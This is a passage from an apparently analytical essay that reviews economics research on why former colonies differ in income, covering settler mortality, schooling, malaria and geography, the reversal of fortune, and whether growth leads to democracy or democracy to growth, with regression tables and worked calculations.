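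The failure of the institutions index is less informative. Regions of one country share a constitution, a central government and usually a court system. These are the institutions that matter most in the theory, and a comparison within countries cannot show their effect. The index comes mainly from surveys that ask managers about bribes, power cuts, access to land and days spent with tax officials. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that it measures institutional quality at all. In a country that collects too little tax, more meetings with tax officials might be a sign of better institutions.

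Easterly and Levine (2016), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, measure settlement directly, using colonial records of the European share of each population. Across 123 countries outside Europe, a colonial European share 10 percentage points higher is associated with about 44 percent higher income today (0.36 in logs). The relationship is more than twice as steep among the 110 countries where Europeans made up less than 12.5 percent of the population, so it doesn't depend on the Neo-Europes. The colonial share also predicts income better than today's share of people with European ancestry does. Easterly and Levine infer that what Europeans brought mattered more than the Europeans themselves.

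This is a problem for the theory that small groups of settlers set up the most damaging institutions. Easterly and Levine find some support for the theory at very low levels of settlement, since countries with a few Europeans tend to be poorer than countries with none. But they estimate that the benefits outweighed any such harm once Europeans made up more than 4.8 percent of the population. Acemoglu and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft, object that the population figures often come from long after colonization began. El Salvador's, for example, is an average over 1551 to 1807. If good institutions attracted settlers, the European share is partly a result of those institutions.

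Easterly and Levine do not claim to know which of the things Europeans brought made the difference. Reddy (2025) points to the settlers' privileged ties with their home countries, which could have brought a colony investment and customers whatever its schools or laws were like. In the bias formula, this would be another direct effect, and adjusting for schooling would not remove it.

### How much is a year of schooling worth?

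Acemoglu and colleagues begin their reply by comparing settlers' literacy. About 77 percent of the conquistadors who went to Peru with Francisco Pizarro could sign their names, as could 79 percent of those on five expeditions to what is now Colombia. Among 631 English indentured labourers in 1683–84, 41 percent could, and about 80 percent of the Europeans in seventeenth-century Virginia had come as indentured labourers. Literacy in rural New England was around 55 percent. The settlers of the extractive colonies were, if anything, better educated than those of North America, so Acemoglu and colleagues attribute North America's later lead in schooling to institutions that supported mass education.

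This rules out the idea that North America simply got the better-educated Europeans, but it doesn't account for how many settlers there were. If 77 percent of settlers can write but settlers are only 5 percent of the population, literate settlers make up about 4 percent of the colony. If 55 percent can write and settlers are 90 percent of the population, they make up about half. Peru could therefore have had more human capital per settler than Massachusetts but far less per inhabitant.

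Acemoglu and colleagues have a better statistical argument. Economists usually find that an extra year of schooling raises a person's earnings by 6 to 10 percent. If capital flows freely to wherever it earns most, and one person's schooling doesn't make others more productive, a year of schooling should raise a country's income by about the same proportion. In regressions comparing countries, the estimated effect is several times as large. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that these regressions attribute to schooling the effect of something else, probably institutions.

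To separate the effects of schooling and institutions, they use two instruments for schooling: primary school enrolment in 1900, and the number of Protestant missionaries per 10,000 people in the 1920s, since missionaries founded schools so that converts could read the Bible. For institutions, which they now measure by the World Bank's rule-of-law index, they use population density in 1500 and settler mortality.

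| Sample and method | Effect of a year of schooling on log income | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 62 former colonies, ordinary regression | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| The same, with instruments for schooling | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| The same, also holding settler mortality and population density in 1500 fixed | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| The same colonies, with instruments for both schooling and the rule of law, adjusting for latitude and continent | 0.07 | 0.13 |
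| 670 regions of former colonies, ordinary regression | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| The same regions, with mission stations as the instrument, adjusting for capital cities | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The estimated return to schooling falls towards the 0.06 to 0.10 found among individuals. With instruments for both schooling and the rule of law, one point on the rule-of-law index adds 1.1 to 1.3 to log income, and that effect remains statistically significant as controls are added.

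Gennaioli and colleagues explain the higher figures by arguing that educated managers earn part of their return as profit, which wage studies miss, and that people learn from educated neighbours. Among 6,314 firms in 20 countries, an extra year of average schooling in the surrounding region is associated with 7 to 9 percent more value added, after adjusting for the schooling of the firm's own manager and workers. But the association disappears in the smaller sample of 2,922 firms they could follow over time. Acemoglu and colleagues add that studies of local labour markets should have detected the benefits of having educated neighbours, and mostly found them to be small.

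Lipset's argument is harder to test with wages. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that schooling benefits other people mainly through politics, because "courts and legislatures replace guns". Everyone in the country would share that benefit, so comparing the pay of two workers in the same country would miss it. Acemoglu and colleagues do test whether schooling improves the rule of law, and find no significant effect once they hold settler mortality and population density fixed. But their estimates are imprecise. In one version, the 95 percent interval allows a year of schooling to raise the rule-of-law index by as much as 0.25 points, which by their own estimates would raise log income by roughly another 0.3.

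### Are missionaries a better instrument than mortality?

Missionaries chose where to work, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this makes their case difficult to make. They argue that chance played a large part in where missionaries went, after controlling for continent, colonizer and institutions. For example, Colombia had 0.05 Protestant missionaries per 10,000 people and Paraguay had 0.65, apparently because Conservatives dominated Colombian politics from the late 1880s until the 1930s. This example is awkward because decades of one-party dominance might have affected Colombia's economy in other ways.

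Acemoglu and colleagues also check whether missionaries went to places that already had more schools. In 24 countries where the missions arrived after 1870, missionary numbers have no statistically significant relationship with school enrolment in 1870. With so few countries, though, the test could easily miss a real relationship. Enrolment in 1900 is a more doubtful instrument, because it may reflect what Glaeser and colleagues say the settlers brought. Acemoglu and colleagues also filled in 0.6 percent where the 1900 figure was missing.

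Missionaries may have raised incomes by other routes, such as encouraging democracy or changing beliefs about women. They would then violate the exclusion restriction, as settler mortality may. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that these routes would make schooling look more valuable than it is, so a low estimate of its effect is, if anything, too high. That is a fair defense of the missionary evidence, but it doesn't apply to settler mortality, which Acemoglu and colleagues still use to estimate the effect of institutions. If settlers had practical knowledge or connections that years of schooling don't measure, the estimated effect of institutions can still include those benefits.

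The low estimates are also imprecise. The Anderson–Rubin interval for the 0.18 in the table runs from −0.15 to 0.41. It includes the return that individuals earn on schooling, but also zero and the 0.35 that Acemoglu and colleagues dispute.

### Can country data separate schooling from institutions?

Cross-country comparisons probably cannot, on their own, separate the effect of schooling from that of institutions. Across countries, years of schooling and the expropriation rating have a correlation of 0.76. Gennaioli and colleagues find that schooling, the rating, geography and population together account for 69 percent of the variation in log income among 83 countries. The figure is 66 percent without schooling and 63 percent without the expropriation rating, so including both explains little more than including either one. Easterly and Levine run into the same problem. The European share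 of the colonial population loses its significance when they adjust for schooling or, separately, for the quality of government.

Instruments were meant to separate the effects of schooling and institutions, but the available ones shift both together. In Glaeser and colleagues' regression, the instruments' predictions of schooling and of constraints have a correlation of 0.82. Acemoglu and colleagues write that each of their instruments predicts only the cause it is meant for. Yet in their two simplest regressions, a one-log-point increase in settler mortality, an instrument for institutions, predicts about one year less schooling, even with missionaries and enrolment in 1900 held fixed. They also report a standard test of whether their instruments vary schooling and the rule of law separately enough to estimate both effects. In all four main versions, they cannot reject, at the 5 percent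 level, the hypothesis that the instruments do not.

The most useful evidence is therefore the return to schooling among individuals, which comes from outside the country data. If the return is similar for a whole country, the education that settlers brought accounts for at most about 30 percent of the settler mortality estimate, and institutions could still be the larger cause. If schooling also improves government, as Lipset believed, education could account for more than 30 percent, but the country data are too imprecise to show how much more.

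## The case for geography and disease

Unlike schooling, which arrived with the settlers, each colony's climate, soil and mosquitoes predate them and mostly persist. If these conditions keep incomes low today, settler mortality is linked to income by a route other than institutions, and adjusting for education cannot remove that link.

In *Geography and Economic Development*, Gallup, Sachs and Mellinger argue that location and climate have large effects on both the level and the growth of income. Disease keeps people away from work and school, and short lives give them less reason to invest. Tropical farmers have difficult soils and no winter frost to kill pests. Countries far from a coast pay more to ship their goods, so they trade less, and new technology reaches them later.

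These claims are about geography's effect on income now. Geography may instead have acted in the past, by shaping institutions that then lasted. The historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff trace extreme inequality and entrenched elites in parts of the Americas to the land and labour that colonizers found there. The settler mortality argument also gives geography a historical role, since it starts with mosquito-borne disease. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson therefore accept that geography mattered, but deny that it still has much effect of its own. In their 2000 working paper, they report that African and tropical countries are no poorer than others after adjusting for institutions.

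If malaria lowers incomes today, drugs and mosquito control would make a country richer under the government it already has. But if malaria matters only because it kept settlers out in 1820, the same measures would save lives but leave the extractive institutions in place.

### Malaria and income

McArthur and Sachs (2001), in *Institutions and Geography*, reran the settler mortality analysis with similar data and more countries. They found that institutions and health were both strongly linked to income, whether health was measured by malaria or life expectancy. In their view, the original sample of former colonies was too small and too limited geographically to reveal the effect of disease. They accept that institutions matter and dispute only the claim that no other factor does.

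Malaria is also partly a result of poverty, because rich countries can afford to get rid of it, as Mauritius, Singapore and southern Italy did. In *Institutions Don't Rule* (2003), Jeffrey Sachs therefore used instruments for both malaria and institutions, and found that malaria had a large negative effect on income. His instrument for malaria was an index of how well the local climate and mosquito species suit transmission. Poverty can't change a country's climate, so the index deals with reverse causation. But a climate that suits mosquitoes may also be bad for crops, in which case the index violates the exclusion restriction too.

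In *The Primacy of Institutions Reconsidered*, Gundlach (2004) tried to find out why the two camps got different answers. He began with a test from the 2001 article, which adds the share of the population at risk of malaria to the income regression for 62 former colonies. He then changed one thing at a time.

| Version of the test | Effect of malaria on income |
|---|---|
| Replication of the 2001 test | Not significant |
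| Updated figures for the deadliest form of malaria | Weakly significant |
| A measure based on the non-fatal forms | Not significant |
| Income per working-age person in 1990 instead of income per person in 1995 | Large and significant |
| Only the 45 colonies that are not small, dependent on oil or short of reliable statistics | Large and significant |

Malaria explains a good deal when income is measured per working-age person. About 4 percent of Brazilians and 54 percent of Pakistanis lived with the risk of the deadliest form, and the regression implies that this difference alone would make Brazil 1.7 times as rich as Pakistan. The actual ratio was 2.4. Gundlach warns against taking the figure too seriously, because he did not use an instrument for malaria in these regressions. But the 2001 article's finding that malaria has no significant effect is fragile, since it depends on which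 of two ordinary measures of income is used. The estimated effect of institutions is also smaller, at 0.69 in the replication compared with 0.94 when malaria is left out.

### Were the deadly places unhealthy for everyone?

A rough calculation indicates how much of the settler mortality estimate could be due to malaria. Gundlach's figures for Brazil and Pakistan imply that log income is about 1.06 lower in a country where everyone is at risk than in one where nobody is. British soldiers died at an annual rate of 8.55 per thousand in New Zealand, which has no malaria, and 483 per thousand in Sierra Leone, where almost everyone is exposed. The two rates are about four log points apart, so each additional log point of mortality corresponds to roughly another quarter of the population being at risk. The direct effect of a log point of mortality on log income would then be −1.06 × 0.25, or about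 −0.26, which is just enough to lower the estimated effect of institutions from 0.94 to the ordinary regression's 0.52. Two countries are weak evidence for the link between mortality and malaria risk, and the estimated effect of malaria on income is probably too high because poverty also causes malaria. Still, even a plausible malaria effect could make the exclusion restriction fail badly.

The institutional camp's main reply is that local adults had some immunity. According to Johnson, survivors of yellow fever are immune for life, but immunity to malaria is less complete. It covers only the strains a person was exposed to in childhood and fades without constant reinfection. Adults with immunity to malaria can still fall ill from it.

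Immunity also did little for people who moved within the tropics. An estimated 22,000 people died in the French attempt to dig a canal through Panama in the 1880s, and only about 5,000 of them were French. Many of the others were West Indian or local workers. We can't compare the groups' death rates without knowing how many workers each had, but tropical disease was evidently a danger to non-Europeans too.

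Gundlach adds that one copy of the sickle cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a painful and often fatal anaemia. Up to 40 percent of people in tropical Africa may carry one copy. At that rate, if carriers marry at random, both partners carry the gene in 16 percent of couples, and a quarter of those couples' children inherit two copies. That comes to 4 percent of births. The disease is a terrible burden on families, but it probably affects too small a share of the workforce to explain much of Africa's poverty.

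Campaigns that eradicated malaria provide better evidence. Blattman, an economist, summarizes research on Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and the United States, which found that adult incomes rose more between the generations born before and after eradication in regions where malaria had been common than in regions that never had much of it. National institutions can't easily explain this, because the research compares regions of the same country. Malaria accounted for a substantial part of the income differences between regions, though not most of them. So disease probably affects income directly, contrary to the exclusion restriction, but the effect looks too small to replace institutions as the main explanation.

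The second reply is that disease environments have changed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2009) describe how new drugs, chemicals and public health measures greatly raised life expectancy in many countries from the 1940s. In related work, they found that these gains had no statistically significant effect on countries' total output. Johnson notes that life expectancy converged across countries during the twentieth century while income per person did not. The income gaps between colonies with low, high and extreme settler mortality are as wide now as a century ago. If disease had been the main obstacle to growth, sicker countries should have at least partly caught up. This is strong evidence against disease in general as the main obstacle, but weaker evidence against malaria, which campaigns have mostly failed to eliminate from the worst-affected parts of Africa.

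Changes in the disease environment also pose a problem for the institutional account. *Unbundling Ex-Colonies* points out that the European powers began their scramble for Africa in 1885, when the disease environment was already very different. Soldiers' death rates from the 1820s may therefore be a poor guide to the risks settlers faced when much of colonial Africa got its institutions. Johnson argues that Europeans did not appreciate the importance of mosquito control until the very end of the nineteenth century, by which time the pattern of colonization was set.

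### Institutions, trade and latitude in one regression

In *Institutions Rule* (2002, final version 2004), Rodrik, Subramanian and Trebbi test the three explanations against one another. Their main sample is 80 former colonies with settler mortality figures. They measure institutions by a rule-of-law index, trade by its ratio to national output, and geography by distance from the equator. They use settler mortality as the instrument for institutions, and the trade expected from a country's size and its distance from its trading partners as the instrument for trade. To make the effects comparable, they rescale all three measures by their standard deviations, which measure how widely countries differ.

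In ordinary regressions, institutions, trade and location all appear to affect income. The regressions predict, for example, that Mauritius should be 5.2 times as rich as Nigeria, and they attribute 65 percent of the difference to trade, 21 percent to institutions and 14 percent to location. When the instruments are added, only institutions have a clear effect. The estimate is 2.00, which means that a one-unit improvement in institutions, roughly the difference between Bolivia and South Korea, multiplies income by about 7.4. The estimated effect of trade is −0.30 and that of distance from the equator is also negative and small, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

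Trade could still matter by improving institutions. Rodrik and colleagues estimate that one unit of institutions adds 0.77 units of trade, while one unit of trade adds 0.23 units of institutions. An initial one-unit improvement in institutions therefore grows to 1 / (1 − 0.77 × 0.23), or about 1.215, and brings 0.936 units of trade with it. The total effect on log income is

2.00 × 1.215 − 0.30 × 0.936 ≈ 2.15.

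The same calculation for an initial one-unit increase in trade gives only about 0.2.

Geography does somewhat better when Rodrik and colleagues try other measures of it. Frost, access to the sea, average temperature and the share of land in the tropics have no significant effect on their own. Malaria has a significant effect when included alongside distance from the equator, about a quarter as large as the effect of institutions. It loses significance when they add tropical area and average temperature, though this is to be expected when several measures of the same climate overlap. They conclude that the evidence gives modest support for a direct effect of geography and shows much more clearly that geography shaped institutions.

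*Institutions Rule* somewhat favours institutions in its comparison, because it attributes to them whatever settler mortality predicts about income beyond what latitude and trade explain. If mortality partly measures how unhealthy a country still is, this method attributes some of the effect of disease to institutions. Adjusting for latitude doesn't prevent this, because countries equally far from the equator can have very different amounts of malaria. The paper is good evidence against trade and latitude as rival explanations, but it assumes the exclusion restriction that proponents of geography dispute.

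Rodrik and colleagues also analyzed a sample of 140 countries that includes places Europeans never colonized. They used the shares of people who speak English or another European language as instruments for institutions. Institutions again come out ahead, by a smaller margin, but the instruments fail a standard test of whether they yield compatible estimates.

### The reversal of fortune

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) finds that, among former colonies, places that were relatively rich in 1500 tend to be relatively poor today. The Aztec, Inca and Mughal empires were among the richest societies of their time, and the countries now on their territory are much poorer than the United States or Australia. If fixed features of the land determined prosperity, the places that were rich in 1500 should still be relatively rich.

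Nobody has income figures for 1500, so Acemoglu and colleagues use the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000 as a proxy for income. A society could support large towns only if its farmers produced a surplus and it could transport that surplus. They also use population density, which is available for more countries. The slopes below give the change in log income in 1995 for each additional percentage point of urbanization or log point of density, with standard errors in brackets.

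| Measure for 1500 | Colonies | Slope | Slope without the Neo-Europes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbanization, main series | 41 | −0.078 (0.026) | −0.046 (0.026) |
| Urbanization, Bairoch's estimates only | 37 | −0.126 (0.032) | −0.089 (0.033) |
| Urbanization, Eggimann's estimates only | 41 | −0.041 (0.019) | −0.022 (0.018) |
| Population density | 91 | −0.38 (0.06) | −0.32 (0.06) |

About 9.2 percent of people in what is now Guatemala lived in towns in 1500, and nobody did in what is now Uruguay. The usual relationship between urbanization and income implies that Guatemala was then about 42 percent richer. The main estimated slope between urbanization in 1500 and income today predicts that Uruguay is now about 105 percent richer, which is close to the actual difference. Adjusting for latitude, climate or natural resources changes the slope only moderately.

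Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to institutions. In rich, crowded societies, colonizers could take over tax systems and force people into mines and plantations. Sparsely populated places had less to extract and more room for settlers, who wanted secure property for themselves.

Some versions of the geography argument allow the value of land to change with technology. Heavy ploughs and crop rotation, for example, may have favoured temperate countries. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European farming reached North America well before the reversal, which happened in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries as industry spread. Coal might explain that timing better, but they find no clear sign that colonies with coal are richer.

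The evidence on towns is weaker than the famous examples suggest. Without the Neo-Europes, the main slope is only marginally significant, and with Eggimann's estimates it isn't significant. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) uses another urbanization series with more observations and finds a positive but insignificant relationship. It also argues that the density figures do not properly measure people per unit of arable land. Density gives the steadier result in the table, but it is a doubtful measure of wealth, since a crowded society may be poor. Under the theory, crowding itself also attracted extraction, so density could predict poverty today even if the crowded places had never been rich.

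The urbanization sample also leaves out sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria is worst, because detailed data are lacking. The reversal is therefore strong evidence against the idea that fixed geography determines which countries are rich, but it provides little evidence about whether malaria lowers incomes where it is most common.

### Places or people?

Acemoglu and colleagues note that the original inhabitants of North America and New Zealand did not become rich, and that many did not survive colonization. The reversal is a comparison of territories, and in some of these one population largely replaced another.

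Suppose that nobody in colony A lived in towns in 1500, but 90 percent of its present population descends from people whose homeland was then 10 percent urban. In colony B, 9 percent of people lived in towns in 1500, and nearly everyone today descends from the original inhabitants. A started far behind B if we measure urbanization by territory, but both score about 9 percent if we measure it by ancestry, so A's later success no longer looks like a reversal.

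Louis Putterman and David Weil made this adjustment in *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality* (2010) by estimating where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. Early development predicted present income much better when measured for a population's ancestors than for the territory it now occupies. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Putterman applied the method to the reversal in *Persistence of Fortune* (2014). They confirmed the reversal among colonized territories but found that the descendants of richer populations still tended to be richer.

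This is stronger evidence against fixed geography than the original reversal, because people kept their advantage after moving to different land. It also weakens the reversal as evidence for institutions, since migrants brought skills and habits as well as political demands. But descent can't be the whole explanation, because Easterly and Levine found that the European share of the colonial population predicts income better than the share of today's population with European ancestry.

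### Temperature and predicted mortality

Assenova and Regele (2017), in *Revisiting the effect of colonial institutions on comparative economic development*, report that among former colonies, average temperature has a correlation of 0.53 with settler mortality and −0.59 with present income. Each additional degree Celsius is associated with a 0.12 decrease in log income, which they interpret as support for the geography hypothesis.

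The same regressions fit the institutional account equally well. Each extra degree also goes with a rating for protection against expropriation that is 0.15 points lower. If each point of protection raises log income by 0.94, as the 2001 article estimates, weaker institutions would lower log income by 0.14 per degree, slightly more than the whole difference. If the effect is 0.52, they would account for 0.08 and leave 0.04 for other effects of heat. Choosing between the two accounts on this evidence requires an independent estimate of how much institutions affect income.

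Assenova and Regele also test the exclusion restriction by controlling for constraints on the executive in 1900. Across 60 colonies, an extra log point of settler mortality is still associated with 0.45 lower log income (standard error 0.09), and they conclude that mortality affects income directly. But constraints in 1900 account for only about a fifth of the variation in later expropriation ratings. Most differences in institutions therefore remain after the adjustment, so mortality would still predict income even if it affected income only through institutions. Assenova and Regele also distrust the 1900 scores because so many colonies are assigned the minimum by assumption, which makes the scores a poor basis for this test.

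The estimates show no significant link between mortality and expropriation ratings within Africa, Asia or South America. For Asia and South America they are −0.81 and −0.76, larger in magnitude than the −0.61 in the full sample but very imprecise. For Africa the estimate is −0.11 (standard error 0.20), so the link itself seems weak there. This problem grows when researchers adjust for region.

In *A Solution to the Debate on Settler Mortality Rates*, Auer (2007) uses geography to defend the institutional account. Critics dispute many of the historical death rates, so he predicts mortality from a geographic model of disease and uses the predictions as an instrument for the recorded rates. Predicted mortality is strongly related to institutions whether he starts from the original figures or from Albouy's revised ones, and the effect of institutions on income remains substantial.

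Using Auer's predicted death rates in place of the recorded ones helps with errors in the records but makes the exclusion restriction harder to defend. Recorded death rates partly reflect luck, such as whether an epidemic struck while the army was counting. The predictions remove that luck and leave only the effect of geography, which critics suspect of lowering incomes directly.

Auer offers a partial answer. Higher predicted mortality in his data is associated with worse institutions in former colonies but not elsewhere. If a bad disease environment damaged government everywhere, the relationship should appear in both groups, so colonization seems to have linked disease to institutions. But the exclusion restriction concerns the effect of disease on income, and this test covers only its effect on institutions.

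Countries that were never colonized can also help estimate the direct effect of disease on income, provided that predicted mortality did not affect their institutions. Auer used them as a comparison group in *Geography, Institutions, and the Making of Comparative Development* (2013). He found that disease directly affects prosperity and that the 2001 method overstates the effect of institutions by a little over a quarter. That correction would reduce the 0.94 estimate to a little over 0.7, close to the 0.69 that Gundlach obtained by adding malaria to the regression. However, few of the deadliest places escaped colonization, so Auer's comparison relies mostly on countries with milder climates.

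## The case that growth comes before good institutions

Education and geography compete with institutions as explanations of why some countries are rich. According to modernization theory, the causation runs the other way, and countries get better government because they have grown rich. If this is right, the vicious circle is easier to escape than it looks, since any growth that bad rulers allow will eventually weaken their hold on power.

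Lipset gave the theory its standard form in 1959. He wrote that industrialization, urbanization, wealth and education are so closely related that they "form one common factor", and that democracy comes with it (quoted in Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, *Income and Democracy*, 2008). As factories replace farms, people move to cities and take specialized jobs that require schooling. A middle class develops with the money and education to organize. It demands a say in government and defends it once it has one.

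Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, explains why development would lead the rich to accept democracy. They compare what they expect to lose to taxes under democracy with the cost of repressing everyone else, and development reduces the expected loss. An extra dollar of tax matters less to people who are already rich. Inequality tends to fall in the long run, so poorer voters ask for less redistribution. Wealth also shifts from land, which owners can't move to avoid taxes, to capital, which they can move abroad.

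The raw numbers fit the theory well. In 1999, 94 percent of countries with income per person above $10,000 held free and competitive elections, compared with 18 percent of those below $2,000.

### Does income create democracies or keep them alive?

The same numbers could arise even if higher income never caused a dictatorship to democratize. Suppose that every dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of democratizing each year, whatever its income, and that every democracy has a yearly chance of collapsing of 6 percent if it is poor and 0.5 percent if it is rich. In the long run, 2 / (2 + 6) = 25 percent of poor countries will be democracies, compared with 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80 percent of rich ones. These rates are invented, but they show that wealth can produce the correlation just by helping existing democracies survive.

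In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and colleagues used data for 1950 to 1990 to distinguish whether income creates democracies from whether it keeps them alive. According to Treisman's *Economic Development and Democracy* (2020), they found strong evidence that income keeps democracies alive and none that it creates them. On this view, growth would do little to end a dictatorship, but it would protect any democracy that replaced it.

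Boix and Stokes (2003) replied that the effect of income on democratization only seems to fade in rich countries because so few rich dictatorships are left to study. Most dictatorships that were going to democratize had already done so at lower incomes. In data going back to the mid-nineteenth century, when nearly all countries were undemocratic, income predicts both the creation of democracies and their survival.

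South Korea and Taiwan are the standard examples of growth that came before democracy. South Korea became a democracy in 1987, and Taiwan began its transition in the late 1980s. Democracy therefore can't have caused their early growth, but the order of events doesn't prove that growth caused democracy. Boix points out that the United States supported South Korea's transition in 1987 but had preferred the authoritarian government during a crisis in 1979–80, when it feared another Iranian revolution. Growth may have made a stable democracy seem more likely, to the US government as well as to Koreans, but the timing also depended on the Cold War.

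### Comparing each country with itself

*Income and Democracy* is the most influential attack on Lipset's modernization theory. It starts from the fact that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, which their different histories could explain. Lipset's theory also predicts that Colombia will become more democratic as it becomes richer.

An invented example shows how the two comparisons can disagree. The democracy score runs from 0 to 1:

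| | Log income, 1970 | Log income, 2000 | Democracy, 1970 | Democracy, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9.0 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Country B | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In 1970, A was one log point richer and scored 0.4 higher, so income seems to be worth 0.4 points of democracy. But A's income then grew by half a log point more than B's, and both democracy scores rose by 0.1. The estimate from these changes is

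(0.1 − 0.1) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.

With many countries, researchers make the same kind of comparison by giving each country its own constant in the regression, called a country fixed effect. This constant accounts for everything about a country that stays the same over the period, such as its colonial history. A similar constant for each year accounts for worldwide trends, like the 0.1 that both countries gained.

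Acemoglu and colleagues applied this method to 150 countries, observed every five years from 1960 to 2000. They used two standard democracy scores, from Freedom House and from the Polity project, and put both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the effect of one log point of income, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Without country fixed effects | With country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
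| Freedom House score five years later | 0.072 (0.010) | 0.010 (0.035) |
| Polity score five years later | 0.053 (0.010) | −0.006 (0.039) |
| Freedom House score, cumulative effect | 0.245 | 0.016 |

The cumulative effect is larger because part of each gain in a country's level of democracy tends to carry over to the next period.

The five-year estimates don't rule out the original effect of 0.072, because two standard errors above 0.010 is 0.080. The long-run effects are further apart, since even a five-year effect of 0.080 would add up to only about 0.13 with fixed effects. Acemoglu and colleagues also used past savings rates and the incomes of trading partners as instruments for income, and again found no sign that higher income promotes democracy.

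But the result changes when the data go back to 1500. Across 135 countries, each extra log point of growth since then is associated with a democracy score 0.134 higher (standard error 0.021). Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to critical junctures, such as colonization, which set some societies on a path to both prosperity and democracy and others on a path to neither. The estimate falls to 0.061 when they adjust for the date of independence and constraints on the executive soon after independence. Among former colonies, the association disappears when they also adjust for population density in 1500.

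This fits the institutional account but is weak evidence for it. Constraints on the executive are one component of the Polity score, so adjusting for them would weaken the relationship under almost any theory. The article also concedes that income might promote democracy over periods longer than a century.

### Why critics still find an effect of income

Fixed effects remove real information along with the bias. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to make income look insignificant. Benhabib, Corvalan and Spiegel (2011), in *Reestablishing the Income-Democracy Nexus*, point out that almost a fifth of the Freedom House observations already have the maximum score. When a country like Sweden grows, its score can't rise, and an ordinary regression treats this as evidence that growth doesn't promote democracy. They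 used newer income data, which cover more years for each country, and estimators designed for scores with a ceiling and a floor. They found a significant positive effect of income even with country fixed effects.

The choice of period seems to matter at least as much. Boix analyzed all sovereign countries with available data from 1820 to 2000, again with fixed effects for countries and years. With observations every ten years, one log point of income adds 0.124 to the democracy score a decade later, and eventually

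0.124 / (1 − 0.374) ≈ 0.20.

*Income and Democracy* had also tested data going back to 1875 and found no effect of income on democracy, but that sample covered only 25 countries. Boix agrees that the effect was weaker after 1945, and he attributes this to the Cold War. In poor countries where the United States feared revolution, it often preferred a friendly dictator to an unpredictable democracy. The 2008 result may therefore be roughly right for the postwar period without holding in general.

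Treisman's explanation is that the effect is slow. Using data since 1820 and fixed effects, he estimates how much a tenfold increase in income raises the probability that an authoritarian country will change its political system within a given time:

| Change | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To at least minimally competitive elections | 0.015 (0.015) | 0.103 (0.058) | 0.369 (0.117) | 0.692 (0.204) |
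| To competitive elections in which all men can vote | 0.001 (0.014) | 0.053 (0.054) | 0.247 (0.105) | 0.549 (0.189) |
| To liberal democracy | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.070 (0.036) | 0.129 (0.056) | 0.227 (0.126) |

In *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, Treisman finds that fast growth at first helps a ruler stay in office. Higher income usually leads to more democratic politics only after the ruler leaves, because new leaders are more willing to risk reform. A study of five-year changes would mostly miss this delayed effect. But the delay can't fully explain why the 2008 article reached a different result, since it also found no effect over ten or twenty years. Treisman's finding therefore also depends on the longer period.

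The table offers less support for the broader claim that growth leads to good institutions. The effect is largest for minimally competitive elections, which many badly governed countries hold. It is about a third as large for liberal democracy, which is the closest of these outcomes to inclusive political institutions. Over twenty years, the estimate for liberal democracy is not quite statistically significant.

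Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, suggest that the original estimate of zero is an average of two opposite effects. Using the same data for 1960 to 2000, they find that income made countries more democratic if they had never been colonized. In former colonies the effect was negative, and more so where rulers faced few constraints in 1900. This negative effect is statistically significant when they analyze former colonies separately, but not in a regression that includes all countries.

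If Cervellati and colleagues are right, each theory holds in some countries. Growth would weaken rulers who already faced some limits and, as the vicious circle predicts, strengthen those who faced none. This conclusion calls for caution because the combined regression gave a weaker result, and because former colonies also differ from other countries in income, region and Cold War alliances.

The source of the income probably matters too. Treisman notes that the only countries ever to have had incomes above about $25,000 per person are developed democracies, dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. Oil lets rulers buy support with cheap fuel and government jobs, so they don't need to bargain with taxpayers. It also holds back manufacturing and, as a result, women's entry into paid work. Treisman therefore says that the Gulf states became rich without modernizing. This is a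 fair reading of Lipset, who never claimed that money alone produces democracy. The distinction between wealth and modernization is also the part of modernization theory most relevant to an economy in which AI replaces most people's work.

### Does democracy cause growth?

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues tested the opposite direction of causation, from democracy to growth, with data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only if several sources agreed, so that a small change in one organization's rating wouldn't be mistaken for a change of regime. They identified 122 democratizations and 71 reversals.

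Dictatorships tend to fall after the economy has slumped, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose output drops from 100 to 94 before a transition to democracy and would have recovered to 100 under any government. Anyone who measures from 94 will credit democracy with about 6 percent growth that it did not cause.

The main method therefore adjusts for output in each of the previous four years, as well as for country and year fixed effects. In effect, it compares a country that democratized with others that had a similar slump and did not. Democracy adds 0.787 percent to output per person in the first year (standard error 0.226), and about 96.3 percent of any gain carries over to the next. The long-run gain is

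0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 percent,

with a standard error of 7. Most of it arrives within 25 to 30 years.

A second method compares democratizing countries with dictatorships, giving more weight to dictatorships whose recent output made them likely to democratize. The estimated gain is 20 to 25 percent. Neither method corrects for a hidden factor that brings democracy just when the economy is about to improve, so Acemoglu and colleagues also use an instrument. Because democracy spreads in regional waves, they use democratization among a country's neighbours with a similar political history to predict whether the country will democratize. This gives an estimated gain of about 25 percent after 25 years. The estimate would be biased if a wave also affected the country's output by bringing trade or stability from neighbouring countries, but it remains similar when they adjust for the region's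 output, trade and unrest.

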